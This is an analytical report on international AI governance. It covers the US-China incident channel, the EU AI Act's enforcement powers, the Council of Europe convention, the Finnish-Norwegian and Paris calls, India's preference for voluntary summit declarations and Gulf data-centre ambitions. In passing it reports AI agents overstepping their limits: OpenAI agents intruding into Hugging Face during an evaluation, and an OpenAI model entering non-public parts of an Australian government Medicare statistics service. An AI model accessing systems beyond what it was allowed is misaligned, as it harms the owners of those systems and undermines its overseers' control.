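None of the published texts is a treaty. In September each government issued its own summary, and neither published a document that both had signed. Under international law, whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties meant to be bound, not on its name. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the signed minutes of a meeting of the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement. The United States and China have no shared minutes, and their summaries contain plans rather than duties.

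The September and November understandings are political commitments, like the summit declarations. Either president could drop them without consulting a legislature, and neither government could take the other to court over them. The planned military memorandum would at least be a single text signed by both sides, but its legal force would depend on its wording.

### Why the two governments talk to each other

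Each country is exposed to the other's AI accidents. Before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. It noted that recent American models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and it expected Chinese models to catch up soon. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council his company had used an open Chinese model to fight off last summer's intrusion by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on closed American models blocked its defenders.

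The narrow format also suits both governments. Each side can veto anything, and no third country can add a clause on chip access or human rights. The United States can keep selling AI to partners on its own terms, and China can keep building its organisation in Shanghai. China also gains standing because the format treats it as one of two equal AI powers. For Washington, part of the appeal is that the venue is small. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

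The earlier illustrative formula helps explain why the United States and China began with warnings rather than limits. Suppose the other side's warnings are worth 10 to a leading state when the channel works, and running the channel subtracts 2 whether it works or not. At a 30% chance of success, the channel is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, and it stays worthwhile as long as the chance is above 20%. A deal on limits needs a chance above 75% when a state loses by restraining its developers even if its rival cheats. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but most changes to them would still leave a gap between the two thresholds, so a state can find a warning channel worthwhile even when it trusts its rival too little to agree to limits.

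### Refusals, chips and everyone else

On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that China wanted the same, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Roytburg took this as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match. The two conflict little while the talks concern a warning system, which puts no rule on any American company. They would conflict more if the talks moved on to limits, because Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails and wanted to preserve the American lead.

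Export controls are harder to separate from the talks. Loosening them was among Xi's main requests in Washington, yet the United States tightened restrictions on advanced chips just before the Shenzhen meeting and blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies within a week of it. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the controls off the AI agenda and confine the talks to a modest exchange of technical practice. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the consultant Paul Triolo thinks tighter controls would make technical talks harder by antagonising China, while the journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider trading looser controls for a safety pact. So far the dialogue has continued after each new restriction, which suggests that the controls do not prevent cooperation that demands little of either side. It is less clear whether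 China would accept burdensome limits while the United States withheld chips, and Beijing would have strong reason to ask for chips in return.

Governments outside the talks have a different complaint. Pakistan, a member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". On 28 September a foreign reporter asked whether China, long a supporter of broad multilateral rules, had adopted the American preference for a narrow deal. Sputnik reported the spokesman's answer that the UN should remain the main channel, and Xinhua's Japanese service reported that he also offered to keep talking to Washington. A commentary on the website of Economic Daily tried to reconcile the two positions by presenting the dialogue as a model for global governance.

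But a warning channel between the United States and China leaves out other countries that an incident may affect. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. If the channel had existed then, the United States could have used it to tell China about the incident, but not Australia, where it took place.

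## Why does the EU want binding law, and where does it want it made?

The European Union has around 450 million consumers and hardly any frontier developers. Its best-known AI company, Mistral AI in Paris, trails the American and Chinese leaders. European governments cannot steer frontier AI by building it, but they can set conditions for selling it in Europe. Binding law suits the EU because most of the companies it burdens are foreign. In the earlier illustrative formula, C (what a state loses by restraining its own developers) is small for the EU.

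The preference for binding law weakens where there is a national company to protect. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha, then its main hope for a large language model. Within months, all three accepted a compromise that reserved the strictest duties for the largest models.

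### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act mostly regulates how AI is used. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Since August 2025, companies that offer a new model of this kind in the EU have had to document it for the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

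The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. A developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed that threshold. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents.

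Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web, it can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

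The European Commission plans to start with private technical talks with developers rather than fines. It calls these talks the "first tool of choice" and says it will use formal powers where they are not enough.

The Act has two gaps that matter for the most capable models. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it covers incidents like last summer's intrusion at Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. The Act also sets no common limit on acceptable risk. Under the code of practice that accompanies it, each developer decides which risks it will accept, writes its own safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

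### How foreign companies come to comply

A hypothetical developer sells €20 billion of AI services a year, including €4 billion in the EU. The largest possible fine is 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million. If the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being fined that much, the fine deters only breaches that would save it less than €60 million. Losing the European market would cost it €4 billion in sales every year, so the power to take a model off the market is the stronger threat.

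Removing a leading American model from the EU market would also hurt Europe, because European businesses would lose a tool that their competitors elsewhere kept. The Commission's threat is therefore less believable the harder a company's model is to replace.

Most large Western developers have signed the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding. Signers get a recognised way to show that they comply, while Meta has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

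EU rules can also affect how companies behave outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect" and argued that it is strongest when running two versions of a product costs more than applying the strictest rule everywhere. This applies well to testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, because the developer trains the model once and the test results hold wherever people use it. It applies poorly to labels on chatbots and AI-generated images, which a company can switch on for Europe alone. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with models that handle both images and text.

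Some governments outside the EU adopt its rules. Norway is not a member and has no vote on the EU's AI rules, but it belongs to the single market through a separate agreement. The Norwegian government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* names the communications authority as the body that will oversee those rules in the country.

### What the EU has postponed

The EU relaxed its timetable just before enforcement began. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly delays the duties on high-risk uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* puts the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics at 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI inside regulated products, the delay is one year, to 2 August 2028.

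The official reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the duties applied. This is a fair reason, but it also shows that the EU legislated faster than its standards bodies could work. The same law added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

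The omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which fall largely on American developers and took effect on schedule. The delay mainly helps businesses that deploy AI in hiring, schools or products, many of them European. National position could explain this difference, but a simpler explanation is that the standards for high-risk systems were late while the code for general-purpose models was ready.

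### Is the EU's market power fading?

Bradford's argument requires both a large market and a regulator that can enforce its rules. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 staff, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French safety organisation, wants the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and expects its first months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

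American pressure is a bigger problem. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would invite the same response. European governments depend on American chips, cloud services and arms, so the US could retaliate in many ways.

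Fewer governments also seem eager to copy the Act. Canada's AI bill, which borrowed the idea of stricter duties for high-impact systems, died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also singles out high-impact uses, but its fines are far smaller than the EU's.

Still, the number of countries that copy the Act is a poor measure of its influence over frontier AI, because almost none of the countries that might copy it have frontier developers. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the code matter more, and they signed despite the hostility in Washington. It is unclear how much the signatures changed, because all three companies had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and might have done some of what they now do under the code anyway. The EU has added a regulator with the legal power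 to check that they comply.

On this evidence, EU rules still reach companies that want European customers, but they spread less easily from one government to another. They also do little about a developer that has no interest in selling in Europe, such as a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights. The EU needs other governments to bind such developers, and a treaty can commit them to do so.

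### The Council of Europe's convention

Work on the convention began in 2019 with a committee that studied whether a treaty was feasible. A second committee negotiated the text from 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The 46 members worked with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, according to the summary in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

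Parties must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provide for transparency, privacy, accountability and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. They must also set up ways of assessing risks and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not limit a model's capabilities.

| Activity | How far the convention applies |
|---|---|
| Public authorities, and companies acting for them | Fully |
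| Other private companies | Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's obligations to them or use "other appropriate measures" |
| Research and development before release | Not at all, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| National security | A party need not apply it, but its activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions |
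| National defence | Outside the convention |

Negotiators accepted the private-sector option to get more countries to join. According to press reports from the talks, the United States pushed for a treaty limited to public bodies, while the Commission wanted it to cover companies. Under the compromise, a party can change its choice later. In its declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU says it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Ratifying therefore required almost no new rules for EU companies, and it let the EU ask other governments to take on duties it already had.

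The convention's national security exemption lets each party judge what its security interests are. An intelligence agency could use a frontier model to sift intercepted messages without following the convention's transparency rules, though it would still be bound by human rights law. The EU could hardly have insisted on a narrower exemption, because its own treaties leave national security to the member states and the AI Act has a similar exclusion.

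The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 May 2026, during a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (CADE, *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*). No other signatory had ratified it by October. The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, although *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) says it never signed.

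The EU's ratification counts towards the five that the convention needs to take effect, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed, because the EU joined as a single party. The three must therefore come from the Council's 19 other members, 15 of which have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The fifth ratification can come from any signatory.

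Several of the 15 are very small states, such as Andorra and San Marino, whose parliaments could deal with the treaty quickly. Even Moldova, which hosted the ceremony, had not ratified. The convention seems to be a low priority for them rather than controversial.

Parties will report to a conference of the parties on what they have done. The conference can make recommendations but cannot fine anyone. According to a Council of Europe guide, non-members that become parties must help pay for this monitoring.

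### The call led by Finland and Norway

Some European governments have asked for more than the convention offers. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a one-page statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold.

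Mills describes this institution as modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The statement never mentions the IAEA, and its wording is looser. An institution that can "enable verification" might only publish testing methods for national regulators to use. The word "mandatory" also appears in the request to companies, so it is unclear whether governments would write the duty into law.

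*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish presidency's announcement, shows that the first version of the declaration had 22 leaders from 20 countries, though reports often call it a declaration by 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen represented no single country. More joined within days, and Perspektif counted 26 countries by 25 September in *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

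Only eight of the original 20 signers were EU members: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which had joined China's new organisation in Shanghai two months earlier, also signed. The signers had little in common except that none was home to a leading frontier developer. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signers on 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

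### France and the Paris Call

France preferred venues where it has a special role. It held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September and used it to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibilities. As a permanent member, France can veto the Council's decisions, a power it would not have in a new institution.

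On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, to agree on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) initially listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

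| Promise | Who made it | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for testing models and managing risk | Governments, researchers and developers | Any deadline, and any shared limit on acceptable risk |
| Publication of non-sensitive test results in a standard format | All signers | Who will run the shared repository |
| Support for independent testing | Developers | When it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
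| Ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Developers | What would trigger a shutdown |
| Faster sharing of information about serious incidents | All signers | Whether to create a mechanism for it, which they will explore |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | When the channels will open |

The shutdown promise is the most useful of these because it covers the stage before release, where the AI Act's reach is doubtful. It is also easy to keep, since any company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. The hard part is deciding when to do so, and each company still makes that decision itself. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

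Even the wording was unsettled on the day. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas where the signers want immediate results, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website omits it.

Neither the Commission nor Germany was on the Dutch list, although both had backed the September call. The Commission can already demand test results from OpenAI by law, so a voluntary promise of testing "where appropriate" adds little for it. The attraction for France is clearer, because Macron could host the meeting and Mistral could sign as an equal of the American companies. Finland and the Netherlands signed both texts, which fits the earlier formula, because neither text required them to give anything up.

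### Why the EU is warier of the UN

EU members hold 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 seats (59%), compared with 27 of 193 (14%) in the UN General Assembly. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, and it has a human rights court whose judgments bind all its members. A treaty written there starts from law that EU governments already accept. In the General Assembly, European diplomats argue over whether to mention human rights at all, and in November 2026 EU members voted against a draft on AI governance that Russia had introduced.

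A UN text weaker than the AI Act would not override European law, even if it were binding, but it could still do harm from the EU's point of view. Governments and companies that dislike the Act could point to the UN text as the true international standard, and a government deciding whether to copy the Act would have an easier model to follow. Busch's complainants had a similar concern when they weighed each ruling for its value as a precedent.

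Either shared values or voting strength would lead the EU to favour the Council of Europe, so its support for the convention does not show which matters more. The September call is better evidence. Von der Leyen signed it alongside the leaders of Kazakhstan and a minister from the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is a democracy. The signatories asked UN members to consider a new institution. The Commission is evidently willing to have rules on frontier AI made at the UN, and with governments that do not share its values, when the text starts from testing and human control.

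## Why does India favour voluntary commitments and broad summits?

India shares the two features that best explain the EU's preference for binding law: a very large market and hardly any frontier developers. Strict rules on frontier models would therefore fall mostly on foreign companies in India too. Yet in February 2026 India hosted a summit whose declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its government also wants things that matter less to the EU, including American chips, a lead over China in the developing world and AI companies that can one day catch up.

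### How India's position pulls both ways

A treaty could protect India's many AI users, which gives India a reason to want one. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that India had become the second-largest market of the AI company Anthropic. Fraud, deepfakes and badly tested models harm Indians, and their government cannot inspect those models. But a treaty could also hurt India's IT industry, which employs more than five million people. Many of them build software for foreign clients with American models, and the industry would lose orders if a treaty delayed those models or restricted who could use them.

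India would gain from a treaty that guaranteed chip supplies, especially after the Biden administration's caps on sales to it. But India gets its chips and cloud services from the United States, so it has reason not to champion a treaty that Washington opposes.

India would also welcome limits on Chinese developers. After a deadly clash on the two countries' Himalayan border in June 2020, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. The danger for India is a treaty that restrains both countries but gives China the higher status, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did. Because India claims to speak for developing countries, it has reason to favour venues open to all and texts about access to AI. That role also makes it awkward for India to support limits on AI development, because many developing countries suspect that the leaders in AI want to stay ahead.

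In the earlier illustrative formula, the value of a universal treaty to India depends heavily on its ambitions. A state without developers, which would lose only 5 from restraint, valued the treaty at 7.5. If India expects to have a frontier developer within a few years and puts that loss at 60, the treaty is worth 0.1 × (30 − 60 + 50) = 2. If it also values access through the treaty at only 20, because it can buy chips directly, the result is −1. India would lose nothing under a voluntary text in either case.

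These ambitions still fall far short of the frontier. The government has gathered over 38,000 GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) for subsidised use and aims for 100,000, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's Press Information Bureau. Some individual American data centres already hold more than that.

### No general AI law, for now

India's IT ministry released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. A committee wrote them around seven principles, one of which, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution, other things being equal. Under the committee's plan, the government would first encourage voluntary safeguards, then amend existing laws where it found gaps and build a database of AI incidents. The plan lists new laws last, among its long-term steps.

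In December the government told parliament that a general AI law was not needed "at this stage", according to Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). It would rely on existing information technology and data protection laws, and on each industry's regulators. The government added that its AI governance guidelines did not permit unrestricted use of high-risk systems. But the guidelines created no new audits, appeals or oversight bodies, so the strength of this limit depends on existing laws.

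Indian officials have no general objection to binding rules. Since February 2026, platforms such as X and Instagram have had to remove AI-generated content, including deepfakes, within three hours of a notice from a court or competent authority, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The government has set strict rules on content, where Indians suffer the harm, and light ones on model development, where it hopes Indian companies will grow.

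The government's view of a general law then changed quickly. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the time had probably come for separate legislation. In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on safety within a month. He still wanted industry to take primary responsibility, and called for a "techno-legal" approach that combines rules with technical tools (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). Two weeks later he said AI's risks had crossed the threshold for a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

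India's chips, developers and market had barely changed in those months, so a new view of the danger explains the shift better than national position does. A national law would weaken one of India's reasons for refusing a treaty, since Indian companies would already be under binding rules at home, but it would not oblige India to support one.

### The Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit lasted five days in February 2026 and was the first in the series hosted by a developing country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) contrasted it with the closed meeting on AI risks at Bletchley Park. India opened the summit to 300,000 people, and Brookings considered it more of a trade show than a policy conference. The organisers divided the agenda into seven "chakras", or pillars, only one of which dealt with trustworthy AI. The others covered skills, social access, energy, science, shared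 AI resources and economic growth.

The Paris summit had already moved the agenda away from frontier risk, and India completed the change. Brookings attributed the shift to many governments wanting to take part in AI and fearing that costs, regulation or unsuitable systems would shut them out. The new agenda also suited India, which had little to offer on testing the most capable models but plenty to show on AI in 22 languages and in the digital identity and payment systems its citizens already use.

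The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) links at least one initiative to each pillar. The Embassy of India in Belgrade has published the full text.

| Pillar | Initiative | What the signers do | Label in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Economic growth | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses | Take note | Voluntary |
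| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a store of tools and benchmarks | Recognise its development | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Science | Network of AI research institutions | Take note | Voluntary and collaborative |
| Social empowerment | Platform for exchanging good practice | Take note | Voluntary and collaborative |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers | Take note | Voluntary |
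| Resilience and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI | Recognise that they would guide the signers | Voluntary |

In diplomatic language, "taking note of" something means acknowledging that it exists without approving it. A government could therefore endorse the declaration and ignore every initiative in the table without breaking its word. The conclusion repeats the label for the summit's guidelines and principles as a whole.

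These labels were already in a revised draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which left the number of countries blank, so they were not a last-minute concession. The draft does not show who asked for them. Washington may have done so earlier, but the wording also matches India's domestic guidelines, so India probably needed little persuading.

The declaration gives safety a few lines. The signers agree that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important", and they recognise industry's voluntary measures. They do not mention the catastrophic harm that governments had warned of at Bletchley. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, pointed out that the declaration also mentions neither the UN's Scientific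 Panel nor its Global Dialogue, which was only five months away.

### Who endorsed the declaration

India delayed the New Delhi Declaration by a day to gather more signatures (Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

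Rival countries endorsed the same text, including Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Iran, and the United States and China. TIME reported that China had almost no presence at the summit itself, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

The list is weaker evidence that India speaks for developing countries. It includes every member of the G7 and the EU but only 12 of Africa's 54 states, about a third as many as from Europe. South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are missing. By the end of July, 13 African states had signed China's agreement to found WAICO, which requires more of them than a declaration does.

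### What the companies pledged

The Indian government also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies. The Asia Group, a consultancy, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies, along with four Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The companies promise to publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity (IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). They also promise to test their models better in neglected languages and cultural settings.

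Both promises are useful to India, whose officials need evidence about jobs and whose citizens often get worse answers in their own languages than in English, but neither limits what a company may build. TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks. Some of the same companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and Delhi would have been a natural place to ask what they had done to keep that promise.

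India also wanted investment in AI and related technology, and Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of it within two years. Nolan reported that the industrial groups Reliance and Adani had pledged $110 billion over seven years and $100 billion by 2035, respectively, so much of that spending will come later than he expected, and most of it from Indian companies. Even so, a host courting investors has little reason to propose obligations for them.

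### India's record in other venues

| Venue or text | What India did | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI summits | Endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul ministerial texts; co-chaired Paris | No |
| Global Partnership on AI | Founding member in 2020; hosted its ministers in 2023; stayed when it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024 | No |
| BRICS | Joined the leaders' 2025 statement on AI; chairs the group in 2026 | No |
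| UN Panel and Dialogue | Let the founding resolution pass without a vote; has one expert on the Panel | No |
| Pax Silica | Joined in February 2026, during the Delhi summit | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Took no part in the drafting and has not signed | Yes |
| WAICO | Sent officials to Shanghai but did not sign | Yes, though with few duties |
| Finland and Norway's call on frontier AI | Not among the signers on 22 September 2026 | No |
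| Paris Call | Not on the published lists of November 2026 | No |

India has joined every broad or friendly non-binding venue in the table and neither of the treaties. But a preference for voluntary texts does not explain its absence from the last two texts in the table, which were also voluntary. Both concern the control of frontier models, and the first raises the idea of a new international institution. India may have been slow, since governments can join such texts later, but its absence suggests that it also cares about what a voluntary text might lead to.

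Through the Global Partnership, India gained a seat at OECD discussions without joining the OECD, which consists mostly of rich countries. In the BRICS statement, India and the other members called for AI governance centred on the UN. Pax Silica brought India closer to the country that supplies its chips, and on the same day the two governments signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India could make all these choices because they didn't impose conflicting duties.

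WAICO was the exception. China and Pakistan, both rivals of India, were founding members, and rivalry seems to keep India out of Chinese-led bodies when the benefits are small. India did join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016. It is the bank's second-largest shareholder and has borrowed billions of dollars from it. WAICO had no comparable loans to offer, only training and help with finding suppliers, which India hopes to provide to other countries itself.

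The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article published eight days after the signing, warned that staying out of WAICO risked isolating India. That overstates the risk, as about four in five UN members have not signed either, and more than half of the first 37 signatories had also endorsed the Delhi declaration. The more realistic risk is that Indian companies would find it harder to sell AI services in Kenya or Indonesia if those countries adopted technical standards written in Shanghai.

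### Treaties that India refused and joined

India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it in 1968. The treaty allows nuclear weapons only to states that had tested one before 1967, and every other party must give them up for good. China qualified because it had tested in 1964. India, which first tested in 1974, called the treaty discriminatory and still does. In 1996 it also rejected the test-ban treaty, which set no timetable for disarmament and could not take effect until India ratified it.

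In 2008, after India reached an agreement with Washington, the countries that control nuclear exports exempted it from their ban on sales to states that refuse full inspections. India accepted inspections at its civilian reactors and kept its weapons. An Indian official who remembers this could reasonably expect a direct deal with the United States to bring chips sooner than a universal treaty would.

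An AI treaty that let existing frontier developers continue but barred newcomers would repeat the division made by the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with China again among the permitted countries and India excluded. India could more easily accept a rule that applied the same tests to any model above a certain capability. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires intrusive inspections but applies the same ban to everyone, and had destroyed its declared stockpile by 2009.

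Climate negotiations gave India another model, in which it accepted treaties when the duties grew with wealth or each state set its own. The 1992 UN climate convention recognised that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", so richer states should do more. India joined the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries, and then the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country chooses its own target. It also resisted stronger wording, and at Glasgow in 2021 it secured a promise to phase coal "down" instead of "out".

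India's low emissions per person gave it a strong claim to do less about the climate, but that argument applies less well to AI. A dangerous AI model is equally dangerous whether a rich or a poor country trains it, so different duties for rich and poor countries make sense for funding and access but much less for safety tests.

### Skilful balancing or a missed chance?

India's supporters can point to one week in February when it joined an American supply alliance and still secured China's endorsement of its own declaration. Brookings praised India's AI strategy as pragmatic. Brookings and a European think tank had recommended "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies what it depends on, spreads its suppliers and concentrates on what it does well. But that praise concerns industrial policy, and a government could follow the same strategy while asking for stricter international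 rules.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, dismissed the declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises". Kak thought the American endorsement showed that the industry approved of the agenda. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought that having any commitments at all mattered, and he wanted governments to build binding ones on them. Nolan reported that people who had hoped for a coalition of middle powers against American and Chinese dominance were unimpressed.

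India could not have produced a binding agreement on frontier AI that week. The American delegation rejected global governance outright, and the other leading developers were Chinese. DFRLab, despite its criticism, accepted that the earlier summits had not been designed to produce binding standards either. The critics have a stronger case about less demanding steps. India could have connected its initiatives to the UN's Dialogue or asked companies to report on their Seoul promises, and neither would have required the United States to accept a new authority.

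India could still lead through its own law. *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times, argued in September that Indian legislation could set an example for emerging economies. Europe's experience suggests that a big market gives a regulator some power over foreign developers. India's threat to exclude them would be weaker than Europe's, because Indian users bring in less revenue and India's IT industry needs the developers' models. But the companies are counting on India for growth, and a testing requirement that matched what they already do for the EU would cost them little.

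In October Vaishnaw also urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). India had favoured broad summits for years, but this proposal was for a small group. The group would very likely include India, which Stanford University's 2025 ranking put third, far behind the United States and China.

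## What do the Gulf states want from AI rule-making?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have about 50 million people between them, too few to make foreign developers follow their rules by threatening to close their markets, as the EU can. But they have state investment funds worth trillions of dollars, cheap gas and solar power, and empty land. All three want to host the data centres on which other countries' AI runs, and those data centres need advanced American chips. Because the US government decides who gets the chips, a Gulf government gains more from one favourable decision by the US Commerce Department than from its vote in the UN General Assembly.

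### Projects and chip terms

The UAE has the largest plans. *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*, from the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, reports that the UAE and the United States signed an agreement during President Trump's visit in May 2025 to build a 5-gigawatt (GW) data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Five gigawatts is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, expects the campus to be the largest of its kind outside the United States. Its core is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Abu Dhabi company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies.

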